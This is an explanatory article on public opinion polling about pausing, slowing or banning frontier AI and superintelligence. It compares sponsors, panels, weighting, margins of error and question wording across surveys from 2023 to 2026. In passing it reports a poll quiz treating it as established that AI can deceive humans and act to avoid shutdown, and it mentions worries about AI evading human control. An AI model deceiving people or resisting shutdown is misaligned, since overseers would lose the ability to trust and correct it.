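# Public opinion polling on pausing or slowing frontier AI development

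## The proposals to pause AI and how polls measure support for them

Since March 2023, pollsters have asked the public, mostly Americans, whether companies should slow, pause or stop developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers or regulators meet a condition. A ban may be permanent or conditional. Much of the polling concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some pollsters call it "superhuman AI". People have proposed several kinds of pause, and pollsters have asked about them in different ways, but campaigners and journalists often summarize the results as one percentage "for a pause".

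### Three proposals

The polling started with an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. The pause was to last at least six months and be public and verifiable. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) emphasized that the proposal would not halt AI research in general or affect products already on the market.

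In October 2025 FLI organised a second, shorter statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text in a press release now dated March 2026 on FLI's website. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (a moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes or that the people doing the work agree among themselves). He saw it as simply a demand for adequate safety measures.

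The condition about the public is unusual because it makes public opinion part of the policy. Supporters of a policy normally cite polls to show that it is popular, but the case for the policy doesn't depend on the results. Here, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain until the public supported lifting it. Polls are the obvious way to measure that support, though the signatories didn't specify a method, how much support would be enough, or which country's public would count. FLI released a US poll alongside the statement, run by the firm Bryson Gillette. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) matches the statement's language, sorting American adults into "bought in", "ambiguous" and "not bought in".

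The third proposal is a bill in the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced it on 3 September 2026 in a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius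 to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the maximum prison term at 20 years and said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill would ban more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the term to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond matching humans, and read strictly, the definition might cover systems already on sale. A respondent who hears a one-line description of the bill is probably picturing something further off.

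This bill is easy to confuse with an earlier one from March, in which Sanders (2026) proposed a moratorium on building new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Polls about the earlier bill measure views on construction, and people can oppose a nearby data center without having any opinion on what companies train inside it.

### Five kinds of question

Pollsters have turned these proposals, and vaguer unease about AI, into questions of roughly five kinds.

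1. Whether AI is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, asked people how they felt about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing". They could answer too fast, the right pace, too slowly or not sure.
2. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Balara (2025), reporting a Fox News poll of registered voters, described a choice between "a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks" and "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China".
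3. A pause of fixed length. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults about the open letter and asked if they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".
4. A halt until safety is shown. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), likely voters agreed or disagreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control of them.
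5. A permanent ban. In the FLI poll, Bryson Gillette included among the possible positions on superhuman AI that the technology "should never be developed".

A figure for one kind of question cannot substitute for a figure for another, because people can agree with one and disagree with the other. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want nothing from the government except better labels on AI-written text, and a supporter of a six-month pause may strongly oppose a permanent ban. Support for a strong measure also does not imply support for all the milder ones. A person who wants superintelligence banned permanently might oppose a six-month pause as an empty gesture, or reject a ban "until it is safe" because it concedes that someone will eventually build superintelligence.

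The FLI poll shows how easily different kinds of proposal are conflated when poll results are reported. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of US adults wanted superhuman AI never to be developed and a further 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (The article discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) In the press release, Hardin gave a single figure of 64% for the view that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although nearly half of that 64% had chosen "never".

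Labels can also mislead. The option that the AI Policy Institute labeled "Ban" in its poll of voters was a conditional halt. Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being" and allowed once research had proved them safe. The pollster Data for Progress combined the Sanders-Casar bill's temporary pause and permanent ban in one question. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of likely voters supported the two together, but this figure doesn't show how many would have supported one without the other.

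### Who asks the questions

YouGov, Pew Research Center, AP-NORC and Gallup poll on many subjects, including elections and religion, and do not campaign for or against a pause. YouGov and Gallup are companies. Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder, according to Mercer and Lau's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. AP-NORC is a joint center of the Associated Press and NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the two as the funders.

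Other organisations poll on AI because they want something done about it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a research and policy group whose *New Polling* (2026) describes its work as educating policymakers and the public. FLI organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Data for Progress is a polling firm and a progressive think tank.

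The two groups overlap. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) covered an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll for which YouGov did the interviewing. Respondents to such a poll come from the same place as in any other YouGov poll, and the sponsor influences the results by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise. Interested sponsors also differ in the answers they want. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), AIPI concluded that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to "an outright ban".

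A sponsor's name is only a reason to read the questionnaire. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), requires pollsters to name the sponsor and the original source of funding. They must also publish the exact wording of their questions and anything earlier in the interview that might reasonably influence the answers. AIPI's poll, for example, asked about systems smarter than humans immediately after a question that told respondents there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI.

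### Panels and weighting

Most of these polls draw on panels, standing pools of people who have agreed to take surveys. The organisers of a probability panel recruit members by randomly sampling the population. For AmeriSpeak, the panel that AP-NORC uses, NORC picks households at random from a list covering about 97% of US households and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. People can still decline to join the panel or to answer a particular survey, and many do. For a poll in July 2026, AP-NORC reported that 24.9% of sampled households had joined the panel and 29.7% of invited members completed the survey, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

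People volunteer to join an opt-in panel, usually online, and may come through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. Members of YouGov's panel earn points for taking surveys. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026) lists YouGov among the non-probability panels, which it rates as fast and inexpensive but limited in accuracy. AIPI's "web panels" also appear to be opt-in. The FLI poll is harder to classify because Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and called them all "randomly selected" without naming the list it selected them from.

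Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three from probability-based panels. Almost 30,000 adults in all answered the same questionnaire in 2021, and the results were checked against 28 facts known from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who said yes to nearly everything. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such respondents are a particular concern for any poll that asks people to agree with a statement about pausing AI.

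The 5.8-point figure does not apply directly to such a poll, though. Pew Research Center masked the vendors' names, so the figure cannot be tied to a particular company. The test also covered matters such as voting and health, where answers can be checked against a true value, which is not possible for opinion on a pause. The probability panels also did worse on one item, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both types of sample. Low response rates give their argument some force, but the Pew comparison is still a good reason to trust a probability panel more when the two types disagree.

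Both types rely on weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the country but only 10% of a sample, each of those respondents counts double. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. AIPI uses a similar list, without region, and also accounts for whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured. If people who enjoy online surveys are more at ease with AI than others of the same age and education, the weights will not remove that bias.

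### The margin of error

In 95 of 100 repeated polls, sampling chance alone would move a result by no more than the margin of error. For a simple random sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of interviews, so quadrupling the interviews halves the margin. The margin is largest when p is one half, and NORC defines its published margin at that value, so one figure can be used for every question put to the full sample.

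Weighting makes a poll's true margin of error larger. When some people count double and others half, a few heavily weighted respondents can change the result substantially, so the estimate is less precise, as it would be with fewer interviews. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate, so the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

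Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of ±2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or ±2.12 points. The squared ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 1,140 people. That is ordinary for this panel, where NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* gives a design effect of 1.81 for another wave. An AI survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had a design effect of 1.67.

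Bryson Gillette reported a margin of error of ±2.2 points for the FLI poll, based on 2,000 interviews. The firm weighted the sample, but this margin is exactly what the formula gives with no design effect. With AP-NORC's design effect, it would be about ±3.0 points. AIPI, a sponsor that also has a position on the issue, did account for a design effect. Its margin of ±4.2 points on 1,007 likely voters implies a design effect of 1.8 to 1.9.

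Reporting a margin of error for an opt-in poll is disputed, because the formula assumes random selection. Langer (2026), a pollster, has quoted AAPOR guidance that calls the practice "misleading". AAPOR's current disclosure rules allow pollsters to report a measure of precision for such samples only if they describe the statistical model behind it in detail.

Even for a probability panel, the published margin of error applies only to a single result from the full sample. AP-NORC's July 2026 poll reported a margin of ±3.7 points overall, but ±6.0 for Republicans and ±8.2 for independents. The margin is also larger for differences between polls. If two polls each have a margin of ±2.9 points, a gap of less than about 4 points between them could be due to chance.

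## What national polls have found since 2023

In the main US polls of 2026, most respondents called the pace of AI too fast and fewer than one in ten called it too slow. Support for policy responses is harder to measure because pollsters have rarely asked about the same proposal twice.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about the pace of AI development in its 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) describes the sample as 1,099 US adults, interviewed between May and July. Of these, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain.

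In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans held that view. Another 19% chose "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure".

Two polls from the spring of 2026 show how much a "don't know" option matters. On May 9–11, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" With only three answers to choose from, 71% said too fast, 27% the right pace and 2% too slowly. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and included a "don't know" option. In that poll, 65% said too quickly, 22% about the right pace, 1% too slowly and 12% didn't know.

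Opinion probably didn't move six points in three weeks. In the later poll, 12% said they didn't know. The earlier poll had 12 points more across the other answers, with 6 more for too fast, 5 for the right pace and 1 for too slowly. The match is partly luck, since the wording and the respondents also differed. Still, it suggests that about half of undecided people say AI is moving too fast when pollsters remove the "don't know" option.

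The share of undecided respondents affects which polls are comparable. Labow reported that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's poll of September 24–28 thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, which is close to Pew's result. But about a quarter of AP-NORC's respondents chose the right pace and 8% too slowly, leaving only about 3% undecided. If half of Pew's undecided respondents had said "too quickly", Pew's figure would have been about 71%, well above AP-NORC's. AP-NORC's figure may be lower because the words "in the U.S." made some people think of foreign competitors, but that is a guess. A January Fox News poll that also had few undecided respondents found 59%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These differences between pollsters are too large to identify a trend within 2026.

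AIMS and Pew are the best pair for a comparison over a longer period, because similar shares of their respondents were unsure. The gap between 49% and 63% is far too large to be sampling error, but it could come from differences in question wording or recruitment.

### Questions repeated over several years

Polls on the pace of AI development vary in wording and do not form a single series. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac University have each repeated broader questions about AI, and some of their results differ.

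Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 (when the wording was slightly different) and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. In June 2026 it was again 52%.

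In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans see more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. That share rose more steeply than Gallup's, from 44% in April 2025, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), to 55% in 2026, as quoted in Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*.

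American views of AI have probably soured since 2025, but the two series that reach back to 2023 show almost no net change, which is a reason to be careful with the 14-point rise from AIMS to Pew. Even if people are no more worried about AI than in 2023, more of them might think it is moving too fast because the technology has advanced so much. Or much of the rise may come from comparing two different surveys. There's no good way to tell without a survey that repeats the same question about pace.

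### Slowing, pausing and banning

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted on July 18–21. According to its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% speeding it up. That pair of numbers seems to be wrong, though many people have repeated it.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares the question wordings from AIPI's 2023 polling. On one question, 72% agreed that "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% took the other side. On a separate question, asked after respondents had read brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The press release apparently paired the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second, which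 gives a ratio of nine to one. The ratio on the first question alone was six to one, which is still lopsided. The press release also gives the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

Support was lower when AIPI asked voters about a stricter measure. According to AI Impacts, 62% thought it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed. For "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", 49% were in support and 25% were opposed. About a quarter of voters took neither side on the legal pause.

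The Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll, taken between September 29 and October 5, 2025, produced two separate figures of 64%. The first, described above, is the combined share who would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is proven safe. The second is the share who support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The second question was broader, because FLI used "advanced AI" to cover both superhuman systems and "expert-level" ones, which perform about as well as skilled professionals. On expert-level AI alone, 17% would never develop it and 40% would wait, a total of 57%.

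Support for a pause also overlaps with support for continued development. Bryson Gillette had people rate several approaches separately, and 64% supported an immediate pause while 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Because those figures total 137%, at least 37% of adults supported both. Some of them may want a pause first and regulated development later, while others probably favored anything that sounded cautious. The 64% is therefore not a measure of how many people would choose a pause over strict regulation.

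The most recent large majority comes from a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the Sanders-Casar bill's combined pause and ban and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams only paraphrases the question, omitting details that could affect the answers, such as whether respondents heard the sponsors' names or any argument against the bill.

Britons gave similar answers. ControlAI commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults on January 16–17, 2025. *2025 Poll Results* (ControlAI, 2025) reports that 73% favored "halting the quick development of superintelligence". That phrase is ambiguous, because respondents could have wanted to halt development or only to slow it. Support was 60% for prohibiting AI from becoming smarter than humans, 63% for prohibiting AI that can recursively improve itself, and 75% for prohibiting AI that can break out of its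 environment. The 60% is close to the 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI that Anthis and colleagues found in the US in 2023. Results from two rich English-speaking countries are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, especially in China.

The table lists the main results. Wording in quotation marks is the pollster's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll and date | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
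|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Anthis and colleagues), May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Sentience Institute | Pace of AI development | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | US adults | Pew | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 US adult citizens | The Economist | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slowly |
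| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 1,604 US adult citizens | The Economist | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly, 12% don't know |
| AP-NORC (Labow), Sept 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AP and NORC | Pace of AI technology in the US | 64% too quickly, about 25% right pace, 8% too slowly |
| AIPI/YouGov (AI Impacts), July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | AIPI | "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | 72% slow down, 12% develop more quickly |
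| AIPI/YouGov (AI Impacts), 2023 | US voters | AIPI | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | FLI | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Bryson Gillette, same poll | 2,000 US adults | FLI | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never, 34% only once safe and controllable |
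| Data for Progress (Common Dreams), Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Data for Progress | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| ControlAI/YouGov, Jan 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | ControlAI | Prohibiting AI from becoming smarter than humans | 60% support |

### Sponsored and independent polls

Campaigners' polls and independent polls mostly show similar support for regulation where they can be compared. FLI found 73% in favor of robust regulation. In a poll with no campaign sponsor, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring whether AI should be more or less regulated, and 75% said more, including 48% who said "much more". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), which surveyed a probability panel that summer, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate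 AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) likewise found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards.

In 2023, a poll YouGov ran on its own account found 58% support for a six-month pause, and a later poll by the advocacy group AIPI found 49% support for a legally enforced pause. The obvious explanation is that legal enforcement is a stronger measure than a pause with no enforcement specified. At least in this case, the proposal affected the result more than AIPI's advocacy did.

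Campaigners and other interested groups have asked most of the questions about banning superintelligence, so there are few independent checks on their results. The closest is the Economist/YouGov poll of late May, which included a statement that YouGov adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die." In the poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. This is consistent with the FLI result, because a person can want superhuman AI delayed without expecting it to kill everybody. Most supporters of a delay therefore probably don't share the view of its most pessimistic advocates.

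### Differences by party, age and sex

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say AI is developing too fast, but the gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", a 22-point gap. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports a 9-point gap in early May (77% to 68%). Three weeks later, the gap was 5 points (71% to 66%), and independents were the least likely to say "too quickly", at 59%, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026).

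The parties may have moved apart over the summer, or the type of panel may affect the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which like AP-NORC uses a probability panel, also found a 22-point gap on whether the government had regulated AI too little (80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans), and its gap was already 24 points in the spring. Annenberg asked a different question, but its results count somewhat against a sudden split. In the same month as AP-NORC's poll, Data for Progress found a gap of just 9 points on the Sanders-Casar bill, with support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Republican support was surprisingly strong for a bill from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

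Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to want AI slowed. In early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. But Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, now above the national average. Jobs may be part of the reason. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they or their families depend on. Young people with this worry may want protection for workers more than a halt to research.

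Women are more cautious than men. In the FLI poll, women made up 55% of those "not bought in" to superhuman AI, and men made up 66% of those "bought in". If women were about 51% of the sample, around 69% of women and 59% of men were not bought in, and men were about twice as likely as women to be bought in. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and found that opposition to a pause in AI research was about one and a half times as common among men as among women. It found no clear difference by party.

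The relationship between knowledge of AI and views on its development is less clear. Bryson Gillette quizzed people on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. FLI presented this as a sign that informed people want tighter safeguards. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who worry about AI would tend to score well. By contrast, 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

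### How much people care

Nearly all of these figures show how people answer when a pollster raises the subject. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people without prompting, was low in 2023. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and under 10% worried a lot. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. AI Impacts reported that under 1% named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Even AIPI conceded in its launch announcement that AI was less salient than other political topics.

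The 2026 polls offer only rough equivalents. In Economist/YouGov polling from late May, 32% of respondents chose inflation as their most important issue and 15% chose jobs and the economy. AI isn't among the 15 options, so the question can't show whether AI's share has grown from under 1% in 2023.

Questions about personal stakes are more useful. In spring 2026, 61% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March, 29% worried about losing their job or hours to AI, 41% did not, and 30% were not working, so about four in ten of those with jobs were worried. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), which reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for the think tank Third Way, concludes that voters are most worried about immediate risks to themselves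 and their families.

AI ranked low in two polls on the likely causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 16% included AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. In an earlier Rethink Priorities poll, 4% chose AI, but respondents could choose only one cause, so the two figures can't show a rise.

Voters seem to feel more strongly about data centers than about any other part of AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people twice, about four months apart, opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had regulated AI too little went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Electricity bills may partly explain the opposition to data centers. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs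 as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts at 24% and job losses at 21%.

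## How wording and the alternatives on offer change the answer

In 2023, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents under every wording pollsters tried, but their lead varied a good deal. Support for a ban is less stable and can fall by two-thirds when pollsters also offer a milder option.

### Three wordings of one question

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 people about the open letter, telling them that it had more than 1,000 signatories, who feared "profound risks to society and humanity". A six-month pause had the support of 69% of respondents (41% strongly), while 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure. The question gave only the supporters' case, which could have inflated support. A few days later, YouGov checked this with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns people different wordings of the same question.

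This follow-up poll surveyed 1,000 adult citizens. When the question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, the figures were 61% and 19%. The last group saw the original wording plus a reply from critics, who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has "enormous social and economic benefits". In that group, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

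YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the experiment was too small to show this. About 333 people answered each version. With two groups of that size and support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between them is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/333), or about 7.4 points, and weighting would make it somewhat larger. The 4-point gap between the bare question and the original wording is well within that margin, so the original wording might have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 3. YouGov could have detected a difference of 2 points if it had split the 20,810 people in its first poll among the three versions.

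Support for the same wording also fell from 69% to 61% between the two polls, which were only days apart. Chance could explain a gap of about 5 points, so the drop probably has some other cause. By the follow-up, the letter was no longer fresh news, and the sample covered citizens rather than all adults. The preceding questions were also different. People in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the follow-up had just considered nine ways humanity might end, and more of them worried about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change than about AI. A pause on AI may seem less urgent after a list like that. Since all of this changed at once, there's no way to tell which change mattered.

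Later that month, Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version, telling respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%. But 20% chose a neutral answer, which YouGov had not offered, so that option may explain part of the lower support. Counting only people who took a side removes most of that problem.

| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
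|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The signatories' fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, follow-up | The signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, follow-up | The signatories' fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, follow-up | Only the proposal | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders in favor, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

Differences in wording, timing and sample together moved this last figure by 17 points. Even at the bottom of the range, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one.

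In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues found 69.1% support for a pause with YouGov's original wording and 65.9% when they framed the question from the critics' point of view. If support had depended mostly on hearing the signatories' fears, it should have fallen much further. But the same people probably answered both versions, and some may have wanted to be consistent.

### What a ban is up against

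The alternatives a question offers seem to affect answers much more than its introduction does. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters three approaches to AI regulation, two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections, including ones to keep AI from helping create bioweapons or evading human control. The "ban" was the conditional halt to building systems more powerful than today's.

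In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. All 1,007 respondents answered all three questions, so support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% because people changed their answer when the alternative changed.

These numbers limit how voters could have ranked the options. At most about 21% preferred the ban to both alternatives. At least 42%, or two-thirds of those who had backed the ban, chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. At least another 9% preferred no regulation to a ban but not to guardrails. As a group, voters put guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", which these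 numbers support.

The wording slightly favored guardrails over the ban, however. The description of guardrails lists the dangers they are supposed to prevent, so a respondent who believes it can choose safety without giving up better AI. Many people who want a ban doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails. A question that mentioned this doubt might have produced a closer result.

The choice of alternative also changes which groups appear to disagree. Women were more likely than men to choose the ban over no regulation (68% to 58%), but 21% of each chose it over guardrails. Women's greater support for the ban therefore seems to come from a stronger dislike of leaving AI unregulated, which 10% of them preferred to a ban, compared with 26% of men. Voters with and without a college degree, by contrast, were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, at 63%, but 13% of graduates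 and 25% of non-graduates chose it over guardrails.

In the same survey, opposition to data centers depended less on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a local ban on new data centers to unregulated ones by 57% to 21%, but preferred regulated ones to a ban by 47% to 38%. Support for the ban fell by 19 points, compared with 42 for the ban on more powerful AI, even though the regulated option also promised protections for workers. Many people evidently don't want a data center nearby even if it is regulated.

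Offering a middle option can reduce the share of people who choose to slow AI down. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 72% chose slowing AI down over developing it more quickly. A Public First poll from the same year, listed by AI Impacts, also let people choose to continue at around the same pace. In that poll, 39% chose the same pace, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. The samples and wording differed, but probably not enough to explain the 39-point gap in support for slowing down. Many people who say "slow down" when the only alternative is "speed up" may be content with the current pace.

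In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most people in the same poll worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so this worry does not usually lead to support for a complete halt.

### Agreeing with a statement

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it, and 8% disagreed. In the same survey, 66% chose guardrails over a ban, so at least 48% of voters must have agreed with holding off and also chosen guardrails.

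Those answers can be consistent. The ban would apply to anything more powerful than today's systems, which is a lower threshold than "smarter than humans". It would also be a law, whereas the statement only concerns what companies should do. A respondent might also think that guardrails against "evading human control" already meet the condition.

Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, because agreeing is easy and polite or because the respondent isn't paying attention. The AI Policy Institute asked for agreement with three cautious statements in a row and got 84%, 82% and 86%. The survey included no opposing statement, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI now, so we can't tell from the results whether people agreed with the content or were just inclined to agree.

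The habit of saying yes is unlikely to account for most of the 82%. In the Pew comparison described earlier, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to nearly everything, and taking 8 points off the 82% would still leave 74%. A bigger problem is that the statement doesn't mention what might be lost by waiting. Almost anyone can accept that a dangerous product should be under control before a company builds it.

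The AIMS survey provides a better check because it included statements in both directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the same sentence with "oppose". A consistent person's two answers add up to 8, because a 6 on one implies a 2 on the other. The averages add up to 8.30, so acquiescence raised each by about 0.15 points. Correcting for this lowers average support to 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4.

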